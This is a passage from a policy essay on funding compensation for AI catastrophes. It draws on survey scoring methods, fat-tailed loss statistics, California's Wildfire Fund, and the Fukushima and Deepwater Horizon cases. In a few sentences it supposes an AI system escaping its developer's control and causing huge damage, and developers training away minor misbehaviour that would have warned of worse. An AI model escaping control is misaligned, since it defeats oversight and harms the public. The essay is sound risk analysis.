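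Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards people whose answer is more common than the group predicted. The scores depend only on the survey, so nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to calculate them.

Suppose a government asks 100 experts whether the yearly chance of a $1 trillion AI catastrophe is above 1 percent. Forty say yes and 60 say no. Those who said yes predicted that 35 percent of the group would agree with them, while those who said no predicted that only 20 percent would say yes. The method combines these predictions with a geometric mean, which gives 25 percent for yes and 73.6 percent for no. The score for each answer is

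ln(actual share ÷ predicted share).

"Yes" therefore scores ln(40 ÷ 25), or 0.47, and "no" scores ln(60 ÷ 73.6), or −0.20. At $10,000 a point, each expert who said yes would gain $4,700 and each who said no would lose about $2,000, even though "no" was the more common answer. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

As long as most others are honest, each expert expects to earn the most by telling the truth. Experts don't know the results when they answer, and people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. An expert who believes the answer is no therefore expects "no" to be more common than the group predicts, which gives them no reason to say yes.

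This stops working if enough people coordinate. Suppose 20 of the 40 who believe "yes" secretly agree to say no and to predict that 95 percent of the group will say yes. Then 80 people say no, but the combined prediction for "no" falls to 44 percent. "No" scores 0.60, and the 20 who still honestly say yes score −0.42. The colluders would lose money on their wildly wrong predictions, but developers could easily reimburse them. If the false answers lowered the official estimate of the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the industry would save $5 billion a year.

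Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a survey in which independent experts far outnumber developers. The government could also ignore a developer's own answer when it calculates that developer's fee. Developers as a group would still gain from low answers, but each would gain by answering high, because that would raise its rivals' fees. This should make collusion harder to sustain, though it could tempt developers to exaggerate the risk.

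The method also requires people to predict the group's answers from what they privately know, so Trout would bar participants from surveying experts themselves shortly beforehand. That may not be enough, because researchers have already published large surveys of AI experts. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Even without collusion, a survey would only measure what the experts believe. A hundred honest experts who have never seen an AI catastrophe could still be wrong by a factor of ten. For a $1 trillion loss, the fund could then charge $1 billion a year when it should charge $10 billion.

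## Sizing a fund when a few losses dominate

A survey can suggest how often AI catastrophes will happen, but a fund also has to be large enough to pay for them. Each example so far has assumed a single cost per catastrophe, such as $1 trillion. But some catastrophes might cost $2 billion and others $5 trillion, and a fund sized for the first would cover almost none of the second.

For some hazards, one event can cost more than all the others combined. These losses have a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that rare, very large events account for much or most of the total. The size of a fund for such a hazard therefore depends on an event that may not have happened yet. A car insurer doesn't have this problem, because no single crash makes much difference to its annual losses.

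### The Pareto distribution

Statisticians often describe fat-tailed losses with the Pareto distribution, named after an Italian economist who studied how incomes vary. It needs only two numbers. One is m, the smallest loss counted. The other is the tail exponent, α, which sets how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. The chance that a loss exceeds x is

(x/m)^(−α).

Suppose m, the minimum damage from an AI catastrophe, is $1 billion. With a tail exponent of 2, 1 catastrophe in 100 costs more than $10 billion. With an exponent of 1, 1 in 10 does, and with an exponent of 0.6, about 1 in 4 does. The same fraction applies to each further tenfold increase in cost. With an exponent of 0.6, about a quarter of the catastrophes that cost more than $10 billion also cost more than $100 billion, and about a quarter of those cost more than $1 trillion.

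Rearranging the formula shows that, to pay in full for all but a fraction p of catastrophes, the fund must hold m × p^(−1/α) each time one happens.

| Tail exponent | 90 of 100 events | 99 of 100 events | 999 of 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.2 billion | $10 billion | $32 billion |
| 1 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 0.6 | $46 billion | $2.2 trillion | $100 trillion |

In the top row, a cautious government can buy a lot of extra safety for $22 billion. In the bottom row, $46 billion pays for 90 events in 100, but covering the next nine requires more than $2 trillion. The amount in the last column is close to the world's annual output.

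### An average that depends on the worst case

A levy based on expected losses depends on the average cost of a catastrophe. If the exponent α is above 1, that average is m × α/(α − 1), or $2 billion when α is 2. If α is 1 or below, the average is infinite.

With an exponent of 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add about $2.3 billion to the average. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they add the same amount. Every further tenfold step also adds about $2.3 billion, so the sum grows without limit. With an exponent of 0.6, it grows faster because each step adds about 2.5 times as much as the one before.

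An analyst can stop the sum by assuming that no loss can be larger than some bound. If the bound is B times m, the average is

m × α/(1 − α) × (B^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − B^(−α)).

With an exponent of 0.6, the average loss is about $23 billion if losses are bounded at $1 trillion, $58 billion at $10 trillion, and $149 billion at $100 trillion. If a catastrophe happens once a decade, the fair levy is $5.8 billion a year with the $10 trillion bound and $14.9 billion with the $100 trillion bound. Nobody has evidence that would settle which bound is right, so the choice of bound largely determines the levy. With an exponent of 2, moving the bound from $10 trillion to $100 trillion would add only about $180,000 to an average loss of $2 billion.

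The largest events also cause most of the damage. With an exponent of 0.6 and a bound of $10 trillion, about 1.2 percent of catastrophes cost more than $1 trillion, but they account for 62 percent of total losses.

### What nuclear accidents have cost

Nobody can estimate a tail exponent for AI catastrophes yet, but nuclear power has a longer record. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. It includes any accident that killed someone or did at least $50,000 in property damage. The cost of each accident covers lost property, evacuation, cleanup, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death.

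The 2011 accident at Fukushima cost an estimated $166 billion in 2013 dollars, nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents in the database. Chernobyl comes next at $32 billion, and Three Mile Island, the best-known American accident, cost less than $3 billion. Including Fukushima raises the average cost per accident from roughly $640 million to about $1.6 billion.

Wheatley and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to the accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, and found an exponent of about 0.55. Their estimate stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 when they raised the minimum cost to as much as $1 billion, which suggests that the distribution fits. But even within that range, the fund needed to cover 99 events in 100 in the AI example rises from $2.2 trillion at 0.6 to $10 trillion at 0.5. They had only 59 accidents, and they warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty" in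 their forecasts.

The choice of bound matters for nuclear accidents too. With an exponent of 0.55, their formula gives an average cost, for accidents costing more than $20 million, of about $1.4 billion if Fukushima is the worst possible case, $4 billion if the worst case is ten times as bad, and $11 billion if it is a hundred times as bad. (The paper's table lists these figures under its other model, apparently because two rows were swapped.) In 2010, an analyst who took Chernobyl as the worst case would have calculated an average of less than $700 million.

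Safety improvements don't necessarily make the tail thinner. After Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear accidents became less frequent and their median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail grew heavier. Better reporting of small accidents may explain part of this, but Wheatley and colleagues note that engineers often suppress small failures in complex systems in ways that lead to occasional enormous ones. AI developers could do the same without noticing, for instance by training away minor misbehavior that would have been a warning of something worse.

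The largest accidents may not follow the curve that fits the others. The four largest radiation releases were well above what the smaller ones would predict, perhaps because an accident can run out of control once it passes a certain point. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) found similar outliers among financial crashes and epidemic death tolls. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might do damage in the same way, and a curve based on smaller incidents would then underestimate the damage.

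Nuclear power is one of several hazards with an exponent below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) lists estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. Deaths in pandemics also have an exponent below 1. Cyberattacks and pandemics are two of the main routes to an AI catastrophe, so 0.6 is a reasonable figure to test a fund against. It is still a guess for AI, because most of the cyber losses used in those estimates were far below $1 billion.

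### When sharing losses makes things worse

Insurers usually deal with large losses by sharing them. Suppose five developers each suffer one loss, drawn from a distribution with a tail exponent of 2, and split the total equally. Sharing cuts each developer's chance of paying more than $10 billion from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent, because when one developer has a very large loss, the others usually have ordinary ones.

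*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that when the exponent is 1 or below, sharing instead raises each member's chance of paying more than any given amount above the minimum loss.

An example with two developers and an exponent of 1 shows why. Each suffers a loss of at least $1 billion, and alone each has a 10 percent chance of losing more than $10 billion. Suppose they split the total equally. If either loss reaches $19 billion, both developers pay at least $10 billion, since the other loss is at least $1 billion. Each loss has a 1 in 19 chance of being that large, so there is a 10.2 percent chance that at least one will be, which is already higher than the 10 percent each developer faced alone. Two medium losses, such as $12 billion and $9 billion, can also make each developer pay more than $10 billion, and including these cases raises the chance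 to 11.5 percent.

When developers share losses, each pays a smaller part of its own loss but also part of everyone else's. If the average loss is finite, paying less of its own loss protects a member against very large bills. If the average is infinite, losses are so often enormous that even a fraction of one is ruinous, and the exposure to other members' losses outweighs that protection. The added risk grows as the exponent falls. With five developers and an exponent of 0.6, sharing raises each one's chance of paying more than $100 billion from 6 percent to about 12 percent.

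The theorem requires every member's loss to follow the same distribution. The losses must also be independent, or related so that a small loss for one member makes small losses for the others less likely. The theorem still holds if catastrophes are rare and most members lose nothing in most years. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) extends the result to some cases where members face different risks, by comparing the pool with a single risk drawn at random.

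Independence is the hardest condition to meet for AI, because one flaw could affect several developers' models at once. If all members always suffered identical losses, each would pay the same with or without the pool. Realistic cases lie between independent and identical losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) shows that the penalty persists if losses are sometimes independent and sometimes identical, but it identifies no other natural model of losses that rise together in which the penalty holds. So the theorem doesn't settle what would happen in an AI pool, although losses that arrive together are normally a reason to expect less from pooling.

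They also studied a market in which firms can trade such losses. The firms never divide a loss, and at most they swap whole losses with each other. But the firms may gain by paying an outside party to take their losses, if that party has no such losses of its own and can tolerate more risk than they can. For AI, the obvious candidates are investors and governments.

Victims might want a pool that its members would oppose. If one developer with $100 billion causes $400 billion in damage, it can pay for only a quarter of it, while five developers with $100 billion each could together pay for all of it. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect that developers won't volunteer to share their largest losses, but a weak reason against a government requiring them to.

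### The dismal theorem

Similar mathematics caused a dispute among climate economists. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman asked how much people should give up today to guarantee a little more consumption in an uncertain future. An extra dollar does more good for someone who is poor, so futures in which everyone is poor count heavily. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that the answer can be infinite if disastrous futures have a fat-tailed distribution and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

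Economists commonly assume that a dollar becomes four times as valuable when consumption halves. Under that assumption, a dollar is worth 100 times as much as today in a future with a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much in one with a hundredth. If the first future has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the second 1 in 10,000, they add 0.1 and 1 to the expected value of a future dollar. A future with a thousandth of today's consumption and a 1 in 100,000 chance adds 10. Each future is a tenth as likely as the one before but adds ten times as much to the expected value. The sum would be finite if the chances fell much faster, as they do in a thin-tailed distribution.

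Weitzman also explained where the fat tail might come from. Even if the underlying risk is thin-tailed, people have to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and with little data they can't rule out a much larger spread than they have seen. Allowing for that possibility fattens the tail. This part of the argument applies to AI at least as well as to the climate, because AI's record is much shorter.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He objected mainly to treating the value of a dollar as unlimited. A society that valued money this way would pay any price to remove a vanishingly small chance of losing all its consumption, and no society does. He concluded that the theorem holds only under special conditions and doesn't discredit ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

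Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that once economists limit how much an extra dollar can be worth, a thin-tailed distribution can justify spending as much on prevention as a fat-tailed one, or even more. The case for spending depends on whether a terrible outcome is likely enough to worry about. Pindyck added that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, along with pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and that a society can't spend most of its income on each of them.

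These replies are convincing arguments against an infinite budget, but they are less help in choosing a finite one. Weitzman had already accepted that limiting the value of a dollar removes the infinity, but the budget then depends on the limit, which is as hard to choose as the largest possible loss. The theorem is also a better argument for prevention than for a hazard fund, since money buys little in a ruined world.

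### Real losses are finite

Wheatley and colleagues grant that no real loss can be infinite, because "the Earth itself is finite," but they point out that the limit could be very high. New York and Zurich are both fairly close to nuclear plants, and making either city uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

Chen and Wang also accept that the world contains only so much money, but they defend models with infinite averages because these often fit the data better than the alternatives. An insurer that averages its past losses expects the average to settle as more losces come in. If the exponent is low enough, the average may instead keep jumping, as the average cost of a nuclear accident did after Fukushima. Cutting off the distribution at some maximum makes the average finite, but the choice of maximum can then largely determine the result.

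Sharing losses still leaves developers worse off when losses are capped, if the cap is high enough. In the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues proved that this holds for payments up to a certain size. If five developers share losses equally and no loss can exceed $10 trillion, each is more likely to pay any given amount between $1 billion and $2 trillion than it would be without sharing. Sharing may help with payments above $2 trillion, but every developer would be bankrupt before paying that much.

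A fund can avoid part of the problem by limiting its payments. If it pays at most $100 billion for any one catastrophe and the exponent is 0.6, its average payment is about $14 billion, whether the largest possible loss is $10 trillion or $100 trillion. A government could then set a levy without agreeing on the worst case, as long as it had some idea of the exponent and how often catastrophes occur. Insurers do much the same when they put a limit on a policy.

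In this example the fund would pay in full for 94 catastrophes in 100, but it would cover only 24 percent of the total damage if the bound is $10 trillion, and less than 10 percent if it is $100 trillion. Victims or governments would bear the rest. Wheatley and colleagues likewise think only the state can insure the most extreme nuclear power accidents.

### California's Wildfire Fund

California recently learned how much one large loss can do to a hazard fund. In July 2019 the state created a Wildfire Fund to pay claims when a power company's equipment starts a fire. The company pays roughly the first $1 billion of claims in a year and the fund reimburses it for the rest, so that victims get paid and the company stays in business.

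Legislators designed the fund to pay out about $21 billion, but it didn't start with that much. Shareholders of the state's three big power companies make yearly contributions, and customers pay a surcharge meant to raise about $902 million a year until 2036. By the end of June 2026, the fund had received $14.7 billion, according to a draft annual report by the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees it. The fund had paid out only $1.13 billion, all of it for two fires started by Pacific Gas & Electric's equipment in 2019 and 2021.

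The Eaton Fire broke out near Pasadena on January 7, 2025, killing 19 people and destroying or damaging more than 9,000 homes and businesses. The county fire department attributed the fire to electrical arcing on a disused Southern California Edison tower (Claims Journal, *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire*, 2026). Edison, which faces a trial in late January 2027, has said its equipment was probably associated with the ignition (Claims Journal, *Edison Says Its Equipment Likely Associated With 2025 LA Fire*, 2026).

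Estimates of the insured losses from this fire range from $7 billion to $22.8 billion. Insurers had already paid nearly $8 billion by March 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insured Losses from the 2025 Palisades and Eaton Wildfires* (2026). The fund could pay less than the insured losses, because insurers seeking reimbursement from Edison may settle for less than they paid. Two reportedly accepted an average of 55 cents on the dollar. The fund could also pay more, because underinsured people and the families of the dead can claim as well.

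In July 2025, officials warned that the claims might "fully exhaust the Fund," the Washington Examiner reported in *Eaton fire could bankrupt California's $21 billion wildfire fund* (2025). Two months later the legislature approved a second account of up to $18 billion, reserved for fires that start on or after September 19, 2025. Customers would provide $9 billion by paying the surcharge for another ten years, from 2036 to 2045. The power companies would contribute $5.1 billion between 2029 and 2045, and another $3.9 billion if the account seemed likely to run out.

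At the end of June 2026, the original fund had yet to pay anything for the Eaton Fire, and the second account was still empty. The second account will lapse if the fund's administrator doesn't activate it by the end of 2028. The original fund can borrow against future surcharges if claims come in faster than money does. But its chief financial officer told the California Catastrophe Response Council in May 2026 that Eaton could be a "terminal event." The council cites an estimate that a fund would need $36 billion, twice the size of the second account, to have a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years.

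California's planners had decades of wildfire records and knew where the power lines were, yet a single fire may still use up everything they planned to collect. This doesn't prove that they made a mistake, since any fund's worst fire can come early. The state could respond by asking the same customers and companies for another $18 billion, but it could not have covered a $2 trillion loss that way.

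### How long an AI fund would take to fill

An AI fund could start with a 1 percent levy on frontier developers' AI revenue. The amount it would raise is hard to estimate because AI revenue changes quickly and companies such as Google and Meta earn much of their money from advertising. If the developers' combined AI revenue is $100 billion a year, the levy would raise $1 billion a year. The times below ignore interest and assume that the fund pays no claims in the meantime. Doubling the revenue or the rate would halve them.

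| Loss | Estimated cost | Years to collect at $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Eaton Fire, highest estimate of insured losses | $22.8 billion | 23 |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 125 |
| Fukushima | $166 billion | 166 |
| Covid-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 16,000 |

The Katrina figure is the US National Hurricane Center's estimate, in 2005 dollars. The Covid-19 figure comes from *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. It dates from the pandemic's first year, so it is partly a forecast. Lost output accounts for about $7.6 trillion, and the rest is a dollar value for deaths and ill health, much of which a fund could not repair. A fund that covered only the lost output would still need about 7,600 years to raise the money.

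Revenue growth would help cover the smaller losses. If revenue rose by 30 percent a year, the levy would bring in $125 billion within 14 years. It would reach $16 trillion after 33 years, but only if developers were earning more than $400 trillion a year by then, several times what the world economy produces today.

If a loss the size of Katrina has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and revenue stays at $100 billion, there is about a 72 percent chance that it will happen before the fund has collected enough to pay for it.

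## Fukushima and losses beyond the insured amount

A catastrophe may strike before a fund has filled, and a government then has to find the money afterward. Japan had to do this after March 11, 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami set off three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The law had required the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to have ¥120 billion ready for victims. TEPCO now expects to pay about ¥13.8 trillion in compensation, 115 times as much. (At ¥150 to the dollar, that is $92 billion against $800 million.)

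### Unlimited liability with limited means

Japan passed its nuclear compensation laws in 1961, when it had only begun to build its first small reactor. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012), legislators wanted both to protect victims and to help the industry develop. They made liability strict, so victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless, and exclusive, so victims can't sue the companies that designed and built the reactors. They also set no limit on the operator's liability, which few other countries have done. The US Price-Anderson Act, for example, caps what the industry owes.

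Exclusive liability made claims simpler. A farmer who had to leave land near the plant didn't need an expert to work out whether TEPCO, the reactor's designer or the maker of its pumps was to blame.

The law exempts an operator if an exceptional natural disaster caused the damage. The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, so TEPCO could have argued that it owed nothing. The government considered the exemption inapplicable, and TEPCO asked for state aid instead of contesting this.

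Operators usually meet the ¥120 billion requirement with insurance. Private insurers wouldn't cover Japanese reactors against earthquakes and tsunamis, so TEPCO had paid the government for an indemnity contract that did. The state therefore paid the first ¥120 billion of compensation. For damage above that amount, the law required the government to give the operator whatever aid it needed, within limits that parliament approved. The law didn't specify how much aid the government would give or where the money would come from.

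A year before the accident, TEPCO had net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion, less than a fifth of the compensation it now expects to pay. By Shavell's reasoning, unlimited liability gave it about as much reason to be careful as a liability cap of ¥2.5 trillion would have.

Unlimited liability mattered after the accident because it let the government keep collecting from TEPCO's future profits. Under a cap, the company could have stopped paying once it reached the limit.

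### How the government filled the gap

In August 2011, five months after the accident, Japan's parliament created a public corporation to keep TEPCO solvent while the company paid victims. The *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 2011) makes the state responsible for supporting the corporation because the state had promoted nuclear power. The corporation can give a nuclear operator money for compensation, lend to it, guarantee its debts or buy its shares. In 2012 it bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO shares and took control of the company.

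The money reaches victims in four steps:

1. The government gives the corporation special bonds, which the corporation can exchange for cash when it needs to.
2. TEPCO asks for a grant when it is about to run out of money for compensation.
3. The corporation cashes some of the bonds, and the government raises the cash through one-year bank loans, which it keeps renewing.
4. TEPCO pays the victims, and the corporation pays the government back over several decades.

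The corporation gave TEPCO grants instead of loans. A loan of several trillion yen would have made TEPCO insolvent on paper, while a grant adds nothing to its debts. The corporation recovers the money later through yearly charges.

By July 2026 TEPCO had made 171 requests. It had received ¥188.9 billion from the indemnity contract and ¥11,546.6 billion in grants, about 61 times as much, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). The indemnity exceeded ¥120 billion because the law sets the amount for each site, and TEPCO had a second plant nearby. Grants were still arriving in late November.

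### Who pays the government back

Every nuclear plant operator, and the company that reprocesses their spent fuel, must pay the corporation a general contribution each year. These contributions have totaled ¥194.6 billion a year since fiscal 2021, of which TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026), a news report on the latest findings of Japan's Board of Audit. Only TEPCO pays a special contribution, which varies with its finances. It paid nothing for fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices caused a loss, then ¥230 billion for 2023, ¥70 billion for 2024 and ¥40 billion for 2025.

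TEPCO owed ¥107.5 billion for fiscal 2025, while the other companies, which had nothing to do with the accident, owed ¥127.1 billion. They recover most of this through electricity bills. The law accounts for customers paying in the end by forbidding the corporation to set general contributions so high that they impose an extreme burden on users or endanger the power supply.

In *原子力事故対応に係る財務会計面の課題* (2016), a paper on the cost of nuclear accidents, Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy acknowledged that the industry should have been building a reserve from the start, and asked who should now pay for the missed years. If operators had paid ¥194.6 billion a year from 1966, when Japan's first commercial reactor started up, they would have had about ¥8.8 trillion by 2011, even without interest. That would have covered 57 percent of the ¥15.4 trillion in bonds that the government has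 since provided. A new industry could hardly have paid so much in 1966, but even a much smaller reserve would have exceeded ¥120 billion.

The government decided to collect some of the missed payments through grid fees, so households help pay for Fukushima even if their electricity company has never owned a reactor.

### Why the cost kept rising

The official estimate of the accident's total cost rose from about ¥5.8 trillion soon after the accident to ¥11 trillion in 2013 and ¥21.5 trillion in 2016. TEPCO's *第四次総合特別事業計画の概要* (2021), a summary of its business plan, divides the ¥21.5 trillion into ¥7.9 trillion for victims, ¥4 trillion for decontamination, ¥1.6 trillion for storing contaminated soil and ¥8 trillion for dismantling the plant. TEPCO's share is ¥15.9 trillion.

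The estimated cost of the Fukushima accident is now ¥23.4 trillion. *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (Japan's economy ministry, METI, 2024) attributes ¥1.3 trillion of the latest increase to compensation for victims, which rose because new guidelines widened eligibility, housing claims cost more than expected, and TEPCO began releasing treated water from the plant into the sea. Storing soil added another ¥0.6 trillion.

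Some of these losses didn't exist in 2011. The water releases began in August 2023, and several governments responded by restricting imports of Japanese seafood. By March 2026 TEPCO had paid more than ¥90 billion on about 1,100 claims related to the releases.

Other losses had existed all along, but victims took years to win compensation for them. In December 2022, after several groups of evacuees had won in court, a government committee widened the guidelines on mental suffering. TEPCO has since paid about ¥348 billion to 1.37 million people, or roughly ¥250,000 each. It hasn't sent claim forms to about 60,000 others, mostly because it doesn't know where they live.

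The ¥8 trillion estimate for dismantling the plant hasn't changed since 2016, even though workers have barely started the hardest part, removing an estimated 880 tons of melted fuel and debris. After three postponements, they took samples in November 2024 and April 2025 that together weighed less than a gram.

TEPCO has to pay for dismantling the plant out of its own income. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, it had an operating profit of ¥337.6 billion, but more than ¥900 billion in dismantling charges left it with a net loss of ¥454.2 billion (Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026)).

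### Repayment in 2050 or 2065

By March 2026 the government had provided ¥11.5 trillion in grants and recovered ¥3.58 trillion. In November the Board of Audit calculated how long it would take to recover the full ¥15.4 trillion. The recovery time depends largely on TEPCO's special contributions and the price at which the corporation sells its TEPCO shares.

The government hopes to make ¥4 trillion on the shares by selling them at an average of ¥1,500. They averaged ¥614.9 in fiscal 2025, and selling them at that price would make about ¥1 trillion. The official plan also assumes special contributions of ¥50 billion a year through fiscal 2032 and ¥100 billion a year after that, compared with ¥40 billion for 2025.

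| Special contributions | Profit on shares | Repayment ends in fiscal | TEPCO's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | ¥4 trillion | 2050 | ¥5.1 trillion |
| ¥40 billion a year | ¥4 trillion | 2054 | ¥4.5 trillion |
| As planned | ¥1 trillion | 2059 | ¥6.6 trillion |
| ¥40 billion a year | ¥1 trillion | 2065 | ¥5.6 trillion |

If the shares sell for the target price, TEPCO saves about ¥600 billion by making smaller special contributions. Repayment takes four years longer, but the other operators keep paying during those years and cover part of the shortfall. This gives TEPCO a reason to claim that it can't afford larger contributions.

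Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. In 2013 the Board estimated that the government would need up to 31 years, until fiscal 2044, to recover the ¥5 trillion it then expected to provide. The Board's longest estimate had moved to fiscal 2051 by 2018 and to fiscal 2064 by 2022, according to the RNA News repost.

None of these dates accounts for the interest on the government's loans, which taxpayers pay. The Board forecast at the time that this interest would total ¥79.4 billion over the whole period, according to The Japan Times' *Taxpayers take note state may need 31 years to recoup ¥5 trillion* (2013). For years Japan's interest rates were so low that the government borrowed interest-free. At the March 2026 rate of 1.287 percent, interest would be about ¥102 billion a year, according to 日本時事新聞. At 3 percent it would be about ¥238 billion, more than all the operators' general contributions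 combined.

### What the payments left unsettled

About 300 square kilometers near the plant are still closed to ordinary residents. Money has paid for new homes elsewhere but hasn't restored the towns.

In August 2026, 176 people who had fled to Hokkaido settled a lawsuit against TEPCO. The company apologized for irreparable damage and paid an undisclosed sum. Seiichi Nakate, who led the plaintiffs, called it "far from enough to make up for our indescribable suffering" and said they had accepted because they were exhausted (nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026)). The plaintiffs also dropped their claims against the government, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable for the accident.

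TEPCO's former executives have avoided personal liability so far. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two of them on criminal negligence charges. Three months later the Tokyo High Court overturned a 2022 judgment that had ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion. It found that they did not have enough reason to foresee such a large tsunami. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that waves of up to 15.7 meters could reach the site, but the judges did not consider the forecast behind that figure reliable enough. The four could have paid only a tiny part of the ¥13.3 trillion, so the order would have mattered mainly as a warning to other executives.

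Still, victims did much better than they would have if TEPCO had gone bankrupt. In a bankruptcy, they would have shared its remaining assets with banks and bondholders, and many of their losses had not yet appeared in 2011. By October 2012 TEPCO had paid about ¥1.3 trillion, 11 times the required security. The arrangement's weakness is that Japan had to invent it during the emergency, and it worked because of advantages that nobody had planned.

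### Could a government do the same after an AI catastrophe?

Japan's rescue of TEPCO depended on an intact state, a single known source of the harm, solvent companies in the same industry, customers who couldn't switch suppliers, and decades to repay. Each condition would be harder to meet after an AI catastrophe, and how much harder would depend on the size of the loss.

Japan's national government still functioned well in 2011, even though the disaster had crippled many local governments. 田中 (2017), in *復興予算をめぐる諸問題と膨張する原発事故処理費*, a study of the reconstruction budget, reports that parliament passed an emergency budget on May 2 and had approved reconstruction bonds and higher taxes by the end of November. The ¥15.4 trillion in bonds for compensation equals about 3 percent of Japan's 2011 economic output.

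The United States could borrow $100 billion after an AI catastrophe without much difficulty, since that is well under 1 percent of its annual output. It borrowed trillions during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it might also be able to cover a loss in the trillions if its banks and payment systems still worked. Those systems might not work after a long failure of the national power grid.

Most of Fukushima's victims lived in Japan, whose government could collect from TEPCO, the plant's operator. If an American AI model helped cause an outbreak that did most of its damage in Indonesia, the Indonesian government would have no domestic developer to collect from, and the US government might not want to pay.

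The source of the radiation at Fukushima was obvious, and the 1961 law had already settled who would pay. A government could copy exclusive liability for AI and direct every claim to the developer of the model involved. This would spare victims a long dispute over whether the developer, the user or a cloud company was responsible. But somebody would still have to identify the model, and even after a very large loss that could be impossible if criminals had downloaded it.

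The other operators could contribute because they could still sell electricity. By May 2012 all of Japan's reactors were offline, but the companies could burn gas and coal instead and charge customers for it. AI developers might not have a substitute. If a government suspended frontier models after a catastrophe, Alphabet and Microsoft would still have their other businesses, but a company that sells only AI would lose most of its income just as its contribution came due.

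If the industry survived and had 30 years to repay the government without interest, a $50 billion loss would cost all the developers together about $1.7 billion a year, which they could probably afford. On the same terms, a $5 trillion loss would cost them $167 billion a year. That is more than the $100 billion in combined yearly AI revenue assumed earlier, so taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

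Japanese households couldn't avoid paying in 2011 because they had to buy electricity from their regional monopoly and could hardly stop using it. Customers can now switch suppliers, and Jiji Press attributes TEPCO's falling sales partly to retail competition. Grid fees still collect money from customers who switch, because every supplier uses the same wires.

AI customers could switch to foreign or open-weight models to avoid a charge, so a government recovering a loss of $100 billion would probably need a charge closer to the grid fee, such as one on chips or data centers. No charge on AI customers could repay several trillion dollars unless the industry became much larger.

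The long repayment period may be the hardest condition to copy. TEPCO can plan to pay until 2065 because people in Tokyo will still need electricity then. Frontier developers are young companies in a market that changes every few months, and some of today's may not exist in 2040. Even for a $50 billion loss, lenders would worry about this and would want either a faster repayment schedule or a charge on whichever companies replaced the original developers.

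A long repayment period would also give the government a conflict of interest. Japan gets its money back sooner if TEPCO earns more and its shares rise, and TEPCO has long counted on restarting its other reactors to raise its profits. The government therefore gains financially from restarts that its own regulator must assess for safety. After an AI catastrophe, a government that had lent a developer $50 billion would need the developer to keep selling models. If the catastrophe had begun with a model escaping the developer's control, regulators might have to choose between recovering the loan and shutting down the systems whose revenue was supposed to repay it.

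After irreparable harm, a scheme like Japan's could help survivors only if there were still a government to advance the money and a later generation of customers to repay it.

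## Deepwater Horizon and the payer's ability to pay

Japan's government had to keep TEPCO solvent because the company couldn't have paid Fukushima's victims on its own. In the Deepwater Horizon disaster, less than a year earlier, the company responsible could pay. On April 20, 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew up the drilling rig and killed 11 workers. Oil poured into the sea for 87 days. The accident has cost BP about $65 billion, although American law normally limited an offshore operator's damages to $75 million.

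### A limit of $75 million

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes the party responsible for a spill pay the full cost of removing the oil, even if it wasn't careless. For an offshore well, the responsible party is normally the company holding the lease. That company also owes damages for lost income and for harm to property and nature. Congress capped those damages at $75 million for an offshore facility, unless gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill.

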